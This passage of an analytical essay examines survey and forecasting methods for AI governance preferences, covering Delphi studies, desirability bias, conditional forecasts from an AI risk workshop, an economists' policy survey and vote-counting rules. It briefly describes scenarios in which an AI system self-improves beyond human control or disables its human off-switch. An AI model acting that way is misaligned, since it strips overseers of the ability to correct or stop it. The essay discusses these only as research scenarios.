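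The team also departed from Turoff's plan by not sending the detailed first-round results back to the panel and by letting new experts join for the second round, which had different questions. They argue that a Policy Delphi should collect a wide range of views and that newcomers could not have revised answers they never gave. But with this design, nobody rerated a statement after reading the other side's arguments. The study is closer to two linked surveys with written comments, and it doesn't show which preferences the experts would keep after a debate.

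### Five ways to govern AGI

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, used a Real-Time Delphi, which has no rounds. The survey was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and participants could return as often as they liked during that time to read other people's comments and edit their own. The survey defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems as well as or better than people do. The organisers sought diplomats, lawyers, politicians, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts.

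Accounts of the study disagree about how many people took part. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) and *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* both give 335, while a separate website's *Expert Panel Evaluation Results* gives 229. According to the full report, The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people signed in, 229 of them answered at least one question, and between 179 and 190 rated each governance model. The 335 is therefore roughly the number who signed in, including more than a hundred who answered nothing, and both figures exceed the number who rated any one model.

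The participants also scored 41 possible requirements for governing AGI on a scale that went up to 10, and the Millennium Project reports the share who gave each one a 9 or 10. Three-quarters gave a 9 or 10 to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch, and 74 per cent to a rule that it must always identify itself as AI. At the low end, only 28 per cent gave those scores to learning from the verification systems of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Respect for Asimov's three laws of robotics reached 60 per cent, though one participant objected that Asimov had repeatedly shown in his fiction why the laws don't work.

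These shares leave out how the other participants scored. For example, a third gave a 9 or 10 to putting UN governance software in every AGI, but the other two-thirds could have given it anything from an 8 down to the lowest score.

For the five governance models, the report gives the full counts. Participants rated how effective each would be, from very high to very low.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Number of raters |
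|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing agencies | 46% | 29% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

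(The Millennium Project gives 51 and 47 per cent for the top two models because it added percentages that it had already rounded.)

The bottom two models, the supervised chip centres and the two-division agency, are almost equally popular in the first column. But more than a third of participants thought the chip centres would be ineffective, compared with about a quarter for the agency. A researcher looking for a compromise would be wise to check the third column first.

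These figures don't show which model the participants preferred. Rating a model's effectiveness is closer to forecasting how well it would work if the world adopted it. Someone might think that putting all the best chips under international supervision would control AGI very effectively, but dread the power it would give the supervisors. Someone else might value decentralised AGI for the freedom it allows, but expect it to be hard to govern. The survey also left participants to decide whether effectiveness meant preventing disasters, sharing the benefits or getting countries to sign up.

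Some comments suggest that participants also considered probability. Several said that decentralised AGI would happen whatever governments did, and one thought it was already too late to control the chips. We can't tell how much such beliefs affected the ratings. Separate scales for effectiveness, desirability and feasibility would have made this clearer, but would have added two questions per model.

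### When wanting affects expecting

Even with separate scales, one answer can influence the other. Desirability bias is the tendency to judge outcomes more likely because one wants them, and less likely because one doesn't. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) looked for this bias in data from six Delphi studies. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they found desirable than to ones they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The difference shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. The bias is most troublesome when the whole panel wants the same thing, because averaging the answers will not remove it.

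Ecken and colleagues compared ratings that participants had already given. They did not change what anyone wanted, so their data cannot show that the desire came first. Laboratory experiments can test this, but their results are mixed, and many of the positive ones come from games in which people guess whether a marked card will turn up. Players have little else to go on, so they may just guess the card they hope for.

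The form of a question also affects how much people's preferences bias their answers. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, participants with a favourite watched most of a close contest, then either predicted the winner or judged how likely each outcome was. Those who made predictions favoured their preferred contestant significantly more than those who judged likelihood. The difference remained even when both groups had only two possible answers, so the finer distinctions a probability scale allows do not fully explain it. A researcher who wants to know whether experts expect an AI treaty should therefore ask how likely it is rather than whether it will happen.

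Desirability bias could have affected the European results even though the panel thought the development it liked least was the most likely. That pattern compares different statements, but the bias could also operate among experts rating the same statement. If the experts who most wanted global governance also thought it more likely than their colleagues did, the bias would have narrowed the gap between the panel's desirability and probability ratings. Checking this would require matching each expert's two ratings, but the published tables give the totals for each scale separately.

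Ecken and colleagues propose adjusting the probabilities after the survey. In a simplified version of the idea, suppose that across a panel's answers, each extra point of desirability goes with 5 percentage points more probability. The experts give a treaty an average probability of 60 per cent and a desirability of 5, which is two points above neutral. The adjusted probability is then

60 − 5 × (5 − 3) = 50 per cent.

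*Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* describes the original procedure as laborious, because it needs a separate row of data for every participant and statement. It recommends simpler methods, such as correlating desirability with probability. Researchers can also try to prevent the bias when they design the study, which is the approach of *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*.

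However, any such adjustment assumes that the link between wanting and expecting is a mistake, and experts can have good reasons for it. An expert who knows that a method of verifying treaties works will probably find a treaty both more attractive and more likely than a colleague who has never heard of the method. People also tend to work for what they want, so a policy with broad support among influential experts may have a better chance. Probability can also affect desirability, because some experts see little point in wishing for something hopeless and rate it lower. If the 5 points in the example came entirely from sound knowledge, the original 60 per cent was a better estimate than the corrected one.

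Asking panelists for written reasons and about their influence over the outcome can help separate these cases. Five members of the European panel's first round worked for the Commission or the Parliament, which have a large say in how much money and authority the AI Office gets. If one of them both wanted and expected a powerful AI Office, the expectation might be wishful thinking or a fairly good forecast of what they and their colleagues were about to do.

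## Predicted effects and stated support

A "very desirable" rating in a Policy Delphi doesn't show what the expert expects the policy to achieve. Researchers can measure this by having each expert forecast the same outcome with and without the policy. The difference between the two forecasts is the policy's predicted effect. If the researchers also ask whether the government should adopt the policy, they can check how closely experts' preferences follow their predictions. In a survey published in March 2026, most economists backed a policy they expected to do nothing for growth or employment, and very few backed one they expected to bring millions of people into the workforce.

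### The AI Pathways workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried paired forecasts in 2023 at a two-day workshop on reducing existential risk from AI. About 20 people took part, some of them professional Metaculus forecasters and others specialists in AI or AI policy. Aldred (2023) reported the results that May in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*.

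The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. In The Pause Perdures, societies decide not to build AI much more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, and enforce the limit through laws and social norms. In Gatekeeper, an international non-governmental organisation controls a single, arguably superintelligent system and uses it for the public good, while a global agency stops anyone from building a rival. In Accelerando, Diminuendo, competing companies develop many powerful systems, and people hand them more and more decisions. Life is good until about 2028, but by 2030 the human population is falling fast and few people know it. In Crash on Takeoff, a company secretly uses an AI system to improve itself, people lose control of it, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

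In both of the futures that turn out well, somebody limits AI development worldwide, so none of the four shows open competition ending well.

The organisers and specialists listed developments that might push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. The organisers then picked American policies and company agreements that might affect the top twenty or so, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Respondents estimated how likely some policies were if an earlier event, such as a serious accident, did or did not happen, and how likely some outcomes were with and without a policy. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so one person changing their mind could move the median, and Aldred warns readers not to treat the figures as authoritative.

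### What a likelier policy is worth

One group of questions concerned AI agents, which at the time were mostly small programs that repeatedly called a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Participants worried that an agent might rewrite its own program to become more capable, then use the improved version to improve itself again. The government could make this harder by restricting access through the model's API, the interface other software uses to send it requests.

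Participants gave a 90 per cent chance of such self-improvement without API restrictions and 67 per cent with them. They gave only a 7 per cent chance that the restrictions would be in place by 2027. The overall chance of self-improvement is the average of the first two figures, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.07 × 67 + 0.93 × 90 ≈ 88.4 per cent.

Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of restrictions by 10 points, from 7 to 17 per cent. The overall chance becomes

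0.17 × 67 + 0.83 × 90 ≈ 86.1 per cent.

The campaign has more than doubled the policy's chances but lowered the risk by only 2.3 points, which is the 10-point increase in those chances multiplied by the policy's predicted effect of 23 points (0.10 × 23 = 2.3). A legislator with the deciding vote can use the full 23 points, while a campaigner choosing where to spend a year should use the 2.3. Aldred calls raising the chance of restrictions "potentially a high impact intervention" for anyone worried about self-improving agents, which is fair only if they are seriously worried.

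Judging by the workshop's other figures, many participants were not that worried. They put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 at 2 per cent, so they cannot have expected this kind of self-improvement to lead quickly to disaster in most cases. If the risk of catastrophe fell in proportion to the risk of self-improvement, the campaign would reduce it from 2 to about 1.95 per cent.

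A policy can also have opposing effects. Participants expected limits on the computing power used to train AI to slow progress and to raise the chance of having more than ten leading developers in 2030 from 51 to 68 per cent, because the top companies could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. Having more leading developers might make the race between them fiercer. The people who discussed this question agreed that the slower pace would probably matter more, but someone who likes having many competitors, or who wants AI sooner, could accept the same forecasts and reach the opposite view. Aldred reports what participants expected the policies to do but gives no figures for how many wanted them.

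### Why the difference may not be an effect

Subtracting one conditional forecast from another assumes that futures with the policy are otherwise like futures without it. They rarely are, as with the government AI project that begins only in a crisis. The workshop's participants put the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 at 30 per cent if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first and 10 per cent if it didn't. (A moderate catastrophe meant a disaster that led a senior leader of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public.)

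A hypothetical example using the 30 and 10 per cent figures shows how much this can matter. In it, half of all possible futures are alarming and half are calm, and restrictions on AI reduce the risk of losing control by 20 percentage points in both.

| | Alarming futures | Calm futures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all futures | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government restricts AI | 30% | 10% |
| Risk without restrictions | 80% | 40% |
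| Risk with restrictions | 60% | 20% |

Out of 100 futures, 20 have restrictions, of which 15 are alarming and five are calm. The average risk in those 20 is (15 × 60 + 5 × 20) / 20 = 50 per cent. The other 80 include 35 alarming and 45 calm futures, with an average risk of (35 × 80 + 45 × 40) / 80 = 57.5 per cent. A forecaster who knew all this would correctly answer 50 per cent with restrictions and 57.5 per cent without. Anyone who subtracted one from the other would conclude that restrictions lower risk by 7.5 percentage points, when they lower it by 20 in both alarming and calm futures.

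The restrictions can even seem harmful. If the government imposed them in 60 per cent of alarming futures and 5 per cent of calm ones, the average risk would be about 5 points higher in futures with restrictions than in those without. This would be true even though the restrictions reduced the risk by 20 points wherever they applied.

Conditional forecasts can also flatter a policy if it tends to arrive together with others. The workshop asked about combining API restrictions with export controls that would make it illegal for Americans to release powerful models openly. Participants gave a 5 per cent chance that both would be in place by 2027, and put the risk of self-improvement at 60 per cent with both and 90 per cent with one or neither. Since API restrictions had a 7 per cent chance in all, about five in seven of the futures that have them also have export controls. For the average risk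 across all seven to be 67 per cent, the risk in the two with API restrictions alone must be about 85 per cent:

(5 × 60 + 2 × 85) / 7 ≈ 67.

On these figures, API restrictions alone reduce the risk by about 5 points, and most of the 23-point reduction comes from the combination. This estimate is rough, because medians from a handful of people may not be consistent with each other, and a small change in the 5 or 7 per cent figure would alter it a lot. Still, it suggests caution about calling API restrictions the workshop's most promising single policy.

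Researchers can get closer to the real effect in two ways. They can ask for separate forecasts for alarming and calm futures, which would recover the full 20 points in the invented example but would double the number of questions. Or they can tell forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the policy for no particular reason and to hold everything else constant. The second method is simpler, but researchers can't easily check that forecasters have followed the instruction.

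### Which of the workshop's forecasts are settled

By December 2026, events had settled several of the workshop's dated forecasts.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Happened in October 2023 through an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| Open-source developers match GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Happened, if freely downloadable models count as open source |
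| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | Did not happen |
| The United States limits computing power for training by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after a moderate catastrophe | Did not happen |
| The American president publicly opposes racing to build AI by 2025 | 8.5% | Did not happen |

Two events that participants thought less likely than not have happened, but five results are too few to judge the forecasters. The results do show that a forecast of whether a policy will be adopted can leave out how long it will last.

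Participants gave a 50 per cent chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027. Whether this has happened depends on how strictly one reads the question. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That is a joint commitment to constraint, though each company sets its own thresholds.

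The deadline for API restrictions is only weeks away. If none are introduced by then, nobody will be able to test the 67 per cent forecast. It will still be possible to check what participants predicted would happen without the policy, but not how much difference the policy would have made.

### A survey of effects and preferences

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people both to forecast the effects of six policies and to say whether they supported them. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The experts earned $100 an hour.

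The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (about 3 per cent) finished the survey. They later dropped some who did not meet the criteria for their group. The economists who remained were younger, less senior and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American ones. The weights range from 0.0047 to 0.0609. If they add up to 1, one economist's answer can move a result for the whole group by about 6 percentage points. The researchers did not weight the other groups.

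Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes good literature reviews, handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unloads the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it completes almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, drafts publishable novels, and drives anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and compresses years of research into months or days. The scenarios describe AI's abilities rather than its use, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow adoption could hold AI back.

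Economists gave the slow scenario 39 per cent on average, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent, though people disagree about what those percentages mean. Every group gave the rapid scenario the lowest percentage. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 thought that scenario more likely, which Karger and colleagues take as early evidence that expectations are speeding up.

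The economists' median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5 per cent a year to 2030, or 3.3 per cent in the rapid scenario. They also expected the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025 to about 58 per cent by 2050, or 55 per cent in the rapid scenario.

The researchers estimate how much of the fall is due to AI by comparing scenarios. Labour force participation starts at 62 per cent in early 2026 and falls by 7 percentage points by 2050 in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million jobs. They warn that this comparison does not isolate AI's effect, since worlds with fast and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways too. For example, a long recession could both slow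 AI research and push people out of the labour force. This would lower participation in the slow scenario for reasons unrelated to AI, so the comparison would understate AI's effect.

Economists given the same scenario still disagreed about growth. Karger and colleagues attributed 16.1 per cent of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to disagreement over what would happen within a scenario, and 0.3 per cent to disagreement over which scenario would occur. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the disagreement within scenarios may have arisen because economists imagined them differently, but the researchers think this effect was small.

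### Six policies and what economists expected from them

Each policy came with a way to pay for it. Three relied on a value-added tax (VAT), a broad sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production.

| Policy | What the government would do | How it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | Pay up to $25,000 a year for courses for people who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation, and subsidise retraining at work | 0.5% payroll tax |
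| Better unemployment insurance | Pay people who lose such jobs 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months, and top up wages if their new job pays less | Employers' payroll tax rises from 6% to 15% on the first $7,000 of pay |
| Universal basic income | Give every adult citizen $1,000 a month | 15% VAT |
| Manhattan Project for AI | Spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI development, and simplify permits for data centres and chip factories | 0.7% VAT |
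| Compute tax | Tax organisations $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy use of electricity for AI | Gives the revenue to consumers |
| Job guarantee | Offer any adult a job at $15 an hour or more, with benefits | 0.5% VAT |

The researchers asked respondents to judge each policy in isolation and to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it, which is the right way to ask about cause and effect. The next table gives the economists' median predictions for 2030, in percentage points. In each pair, the first figure reflects their own expectations about AI and the second assumes the rapid scenario. The last two columns show the shares who did and did not want the policy. The rest were unsure.

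| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 | 71.8% | 19.9% |
| Better unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% | 17.6% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Universal basic income | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37.4% | 38.2% |
| Compute tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% | 45.9% |
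| Job guarantee | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 | 13.7% | 56.8% |

The job guarantee has the largest predicted benefit for participation and the least support. Economists expected it to bring 5.5 million people into the labour force in the rapid scenario, yet only about one in seven economists wanted it. The 5.5 million figure is based on one percentage point being about 2.76 million people, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with its academic partners.

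Economists predicted that neither better unemployment insurance nor the compute tax would affect growth or labor force participation, but twice as many supported the insurance. Their predictions about growth and participation therefore cannot explain the difference in support.

Karger and colleagues conclude that wider economic and social considerations mostly drive economists' preferences. The comparison supports this conclusion, although economists can disagree about an effect even when their median prediction is zero. Some thought better unemployment insurance would keep people in the labour force because recipients would have to look for work. Others thought that 18 months of generous benefits would discourage people from taking jobs. An economist who strongly expected the first effect could have a good economic reason to support the policy, despite the group's median of zero.

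The predicted effects are also very small compared with the uncertainty about overall economic growth. The median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that annual growth to 2030 would be below 1 per cent and the same chance that it would be above 4 per cent. If Congress funded the Manhattan Project for AI, nobody could tell from the growth figures alone whether it had contributed 0.3 percentage points, 0.1 or nothing.

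The project's predicted effect on growth is slightly smaller in the rapid scenario. This may be because the project is meant to make AI more capable, but the scenario already fixes how capable AI is in 2030, so much of what the project might achieve is already built in. To account for this, the researchers also asked how the project would change the probability of each scenario.

### What else economists weighed

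The researchers asked respondents to explain their forecasts, then used language models and some human reading to identify common themes. Those explanations concern the policies' effects on growth and participation, so they are only indirect evidence of why people supported or opposed a policy. Still, they include several considerations beyond those two outcomes.

The participation rate does not measure what kind of work people do. It rises by the same amount whether a new worker builds something useful or just fills time, and several economists expected the job guarantee to create jobs that just fill time. One called it "expensive make-work". Others thought it would draw workers away from more productive employers. Economists expected universal basic income to reduce participation by 2 points because some people would choose to stop working, but the rate does not measure whether those people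 would be better off. An economist who is happy for tired workers to retire early could predict the same fall and still vote yes.

Some economists also valued unemployment insurance for stability, because it would maintain household spending and reduce the lasting damage of losing a job. These are reasonable grounds for supporting a policy that does not increase growth.

Respondents also considered how well the government would carry out a policy. Some praised the Manhattan Project policy for easing energy bottlenecks, while some economists criticized it because they expected politicians to direct the subsidies badly. One economist thought most of the benefit would come from looser restrictions on things like energy, and might have preferred the permits without the $120 billion, but the two were available only as a package.

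The package also included the tax. Respondents could choose "Yes, with at most minor alterations", "No" or "Unsure", so someone who liked a policy but hated its tax had good reason not to choose yes. This matters most for universal basic income. Each adult would receive $12,000 a year, but anyone who spent $80,000 would pay the same amount in VAT if sellers passed on the whole tax. Many economists named the 15 per cent VAT as a drag on the economy, and an economist who favoured a basic income funded by a wealth tax could reasonably have said no to this one. The result was 37.4 per cent in favour and 38.2 per cent against, close enough that a single heavily weighted economist could have reversed it.

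Economists preferred the Manhattan Project to the job guarantee even though the project required a higher VAT, so the tax does not explain their preference. The guarantee may have been underfunded. If a 0.7 per cent VAT raises the project's $120 billion, a 0.5 per cent VAT raises about $86 billion. At $15 an hour, that would pay the wages of roughly 2.7 million full-time workers, with nothing left for benefits, materials or supervision. It would not cover the 5.5 million people whom economists expected to join the labour force in the rapid scenario, let alone anyone who left an existing job for a guaranteed one. An economist who liked the idea of a guarantee could therefore still reject this version as unaffordable.

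### Where the groups differ

All four groups mostly support retraining and better unemployment insurance. They disagree much more about the other policies.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Better unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
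| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Compute tax | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

(The figure of 55.8 per cent appears twice by coincidence. It is economists' support for the Manhattan Project and AI experts' support for unemployment insurance, which makes the paper's main chart easy to misread.)

AI experts predicted that the Manhattan Project would add a median of 0.4 to 0.5 points to annual growth, compared with the economists' 0.2 to 0.3, but they were much less likely to want it. Karger and colleagues suggest that AI experts may fear that government-directed research would crowd out more efficient private work. That is hard to reconcile with the experts' own forecasts, because a project that displaced better research should add less to growth. Some of them may instead expect the project to succeed and, like Barnett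 and Scher, fear the consequences. A forecast of economic growth in 2030 would capture little of that fear. The survey does not establish which explanation is right, and the group combines company staff with policy researchers, who may have different reasons.

Economists and the public differed most in their support for the job guarantee, which members of the public were four times as likely as economists to support. Their forecasts of its effect were much closer. The public's median prediction was that the guarantee would raise participation by 2 points, while the economists' was 1 point under their own expectations about AI and 2 points in the rapid scenario. The two groups also had similar expectations for growth and participation overall. Something other than these forecasts must therefore account for most of the gap in support. The groups could have different values, such as how important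 they think it is for everyone to have a job, or they could disagree about facts the survey did not ask them to forecast, such as how much useful work the government would find for people to do.

A larger share of the public than of economists supported every policy except the Manhattan Project. The public also thought all six policies more likely to happen than economists did. Their median chance of the United States adopting a job guarantee by the end of 2026 was 10 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for economists and zero for superforecasters. Desirability bias could have contributed to the higher forecasts, but the public also gave the Manhattan Project a higher chance than economists did, despite supporting it less. A simpler explanation is that many people overestimate how quickly Congress acts. Economists generally separated whether they supported a policy from how likely they thought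 it was. Nearly three-quarters wanted retraining support, but they gave it only a 10 per cent chance.

### One answer for every scenario

Respondents forecast each policy's effects twice, once under their own expectations about AI and once under the rapid scenario. They said only once whether they supported the policy, with no scenario specified. In that answer, 13.7 per cent of economists wanted a job guarantee, but the support figures do not show what share would want one if AI replaced most workers.

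The written comments suggest that the policies' effects could be quite different in the rapid scenario. Some economists who discussed it thought that a job guarantee could help growth by maintaining demand and social stability, and some respondents thought that a universal basic income would become inevitable. One economist observed that the country would be so much richer that $1,000 a month would do less to discourage work. Retraining, the economists' favourite policy, might work less well, because several doubted that people could retrain as quickly as AI improved.

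Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 per cent chance on average, so most of them were probably thinking mainly of slower progress when they said what they wanted. The survey also did not specify when the government should act. An economist who would want a basic income in 2035, but only if mass unemployment had arrived by then, had to choose between "No" and "Unsure", and would look the same in the results as someone who opposed it on principle. Asking about support again for each of the three scenarios would have distinguished these two economists, but it would have added 18 short questions to a survey that already took eight hours.

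## Turning answers into scores and rankings

If an economist supports both retraining and a Manhattan Project for AI, researchers still don't know which one the economist would keep if Congress paid for only one. To rank strategies, researchers need people to compare them and a rule for combining the answers of people who disagree. Several rules are reasonable, and which strategy comes first can depend on the rule used.

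### When counting methods disagree

In an invented example, 100 experts rate three strategies from 0 to 10. Under rapid development, governments help developers move as fast as they can. Under open competition, many rival developers work without central control. Under shared decision-making, experts, the public and affected countries have a recognised role. The experts fall into three groups, and everyone in a group gives the same ratings.

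| Group | Rapid development | Open competition | Shared decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 experts | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 35 experts | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 25 experts | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The next table counts these ratings in five ways.

| Method | Rapid development | Open competition | Shared decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | **40** | 25 | 35 |
| Share giving a 6 or more | 40% | **100%** | 60% |
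| Mean rating | 5.05 | 6.25 | **7.00** |
| Rank points (2 for first place, 1 for second) | 80 | **125** | 95 |
| Head-to-head wins | 0 | **2** | 1 |

Rapid development is the most common first choice, but the other 60 experts all rank it last. Open competition has the most support if the researchers count a score of 6 as support. If they set the threshold at 7, its support falls to 25 per cent and rapid development leads with 40 per cent.

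The mean reflects how strongly people feel. Shared decision-making has the highest mean because 35 experts give it a 10. If they had given it a 7, its mean would be 5.95 and open competition would lead, although nobody's order of preference would have changed. Using the mean assumes that one expert's 10 expresses the same strength of feeling as another's, but some people avoid the ends of a scale.

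Rank points avoid that assumption by leaving out how strongly experts feel. An expert who barely prefers one strategy to another then has as much influence on how the two are ranked as one who thinks lives depend on the choice.

In a head-to-head comparison, people choose between two strategies at a time. Open competition beats rapid development by 60 to 40 and shared decision-making by 65 to 35. This makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head-to-head, even though it has the fewest first choices of the three.

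Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the 35 supporters of shared decision-making preferred rapid development to open competition. Rapid development would then beat open competition by 75 to 25, while open competition would still beat shared decision-making by 65 to 35, and shared decision-making would still beat rapid development by 60 to 40. Each expert's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. A researcher who asked experts to compare only two of the three pairs would miss it.

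### A head-to-head poll of American voters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports head-to-head choices about AI policy made by voters rather than experts. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It recruited them from online panels that people choose to join and wrote the questions itself.

Three of the questions each compared two of three policies for the most advanced AI. Mandatory standards would make companies build in protections against extreme risks. A ban would stop companies from building more powerful systems until research proved them safe. With no regulation, users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity.

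| Choice | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |

Mandatory standards are the Condorcet winner, meaning they beat every other option in head-to-head comparisons. The results form a consistent order, with the ban second and no regulation last. The margins are far too large for sampling error to explain.

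The 63 per cent who chose the ban over no regulation did not necessarily want a ban. The institute interprets their answer mostly as a rejection of having no rules, and its questions about local data centres support that interpretation. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57 per cent of voters chose to ban data centres from their area and 21 per cent chose to allow them. When the alternative to an identically worded ban was a data centre with safety rules and protections for workers, 38 per cent chose the ban and 47 per cent chose the regulated data centre. Anyone who quotes the 57 per cent should therefore also mention the alternative voters were offered.

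Mandatory standards had the advantage of being the middle option. If voters differ mainly in how much regulation they want, a middle option can beat both a ban and no regulation, because supporters of each extreme prefer it to the other extreme. If the institute had instead compared the standards with a ban and with government licensing of every large model, the standards would have been the lightest option and might have lost to licensing.

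The descriptions probably helped the standards too. Voters read that the standards would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, goals that few people would vote against. The AI Policy Institute says that it paired each option with its strongest objection. It also points out that the results were similar when it had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023. This gives some reassurance about the panel, but it doesn't test the effect of the wording, because YouGov used the same words.

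### Scoring strategies across scenarios

A strategy may work well in one future and badly in another, so an expert may find it hard to give it a single rating. Decision analysts deal with this by judging each strategy separately in each scenario and on each criterion, such as economic growth or safety, and then adding up the results. Stewart, French and Rios (2013), in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*, give this formula for a strategy's total value:

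Vᵢ = Σⱼ Σᵣ wⱼᵣ × vⱼᵣ(zᵢⱼᵣ)

Here *i* is the strategy, *j* the criterion and *r* the scenario. The term zᵢⱼᵣ is how the strategy performs on that criterion in that scenario, and *v* converts this into a value, often from 0 for the worst strategy to 100 for the best. The weight *w* is the criterion's importance in the scenario, and the two Σ signs denote sums over all criteria and scenarios.

To set the weights, Stewart and colleagues have the decision-maker consider how much it would matter to go from the worst strategy's performance on each criterion to the best strategy's. If every AI strategy were equally safe in a slow scenario, safety would get no weight there, however much the decision-maker cared about it, because it could not help them choose.

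An invented decision about farming in a developing country that may face drier weather illustrates the method. The government can keep its current crops, switch to genetically modified varieties, or switch to hardier but less productive crops. Across three criteria and four scenarios, the modified varieties score 57.5 out of 100, the current crops 51.4 and the hardier crops 47.2. The modified varieties rank last on cost in every scenario and last on environmental damage in two. They still score highest overall because they produce the most food in every scenario and food production has 57 per cent of the weight, so anyone who disagrees with the result can see which weight to question.

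The weights may also differ between scenarios. Stewart and colleagues suggest that politicians might care more about conservation, relative to equality, in an economic boom than in a recession. Similarly, an AI expert might give more weight to protecting jobs in a scenario where AI is replacing workers quickly.

Combining the criteria within each scenario before comparing scenarios can hide a difference between strategies. Suppose the criteria are the interests of AI companies and of the public. Strategy A satisfies both in one scenario and neither in the other. Strategy B satisfies only the companies in one scenario and only the public in the other. With equal weights, B gets half marks in both scenarios and looks safer than A, which gets full marks in one and zero in the other. But B always leaves one side with nothing, whereas A treats both sides alike in each scenario. Stewart and colleagues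 argue that a rational person could prefer either strategy, so the method should not rule one out.

### A worked example

The calculation is simpler if experts give each strategy one overall rating in each scenario, because then only the scenarios need weights. The ratings below are invented. The weights are the average probabilities that economists gave to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

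| Strategy | Slow progress (0.386) | Moderate progress (0.474) | Rapid progress (0.140) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid development | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6.21 |
| Open competition | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.72 |
| Shared decision-making | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.89 |

For rapid development, the sum is

0.386 × 8 + 0.474 × 6 + 0.140 × 2 = 6.21.

Rapid development ranks first, but shared decision-making would overtake it, by 6.01 to 5.97, if the economists moved 4 percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid progress. A change of that size is plausible, since a separate panel that answered in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely.

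Open competition cannot come first with any set of weights. It beats rapid development only if rapid progress is more likely than slow progress, and it beats shared decision-making only if slow progress is more than four times as likely as rapid progress, so it cannot beat both. The three scores alone don't show this, because open competition is less than half a point behind the leader.

Decision-makers who would rather not rely on probabilities can rank the strategies by each one's worst rating. Shared decision-making then comes first with 5, followed by open competition with 4 and rapid development with 2.

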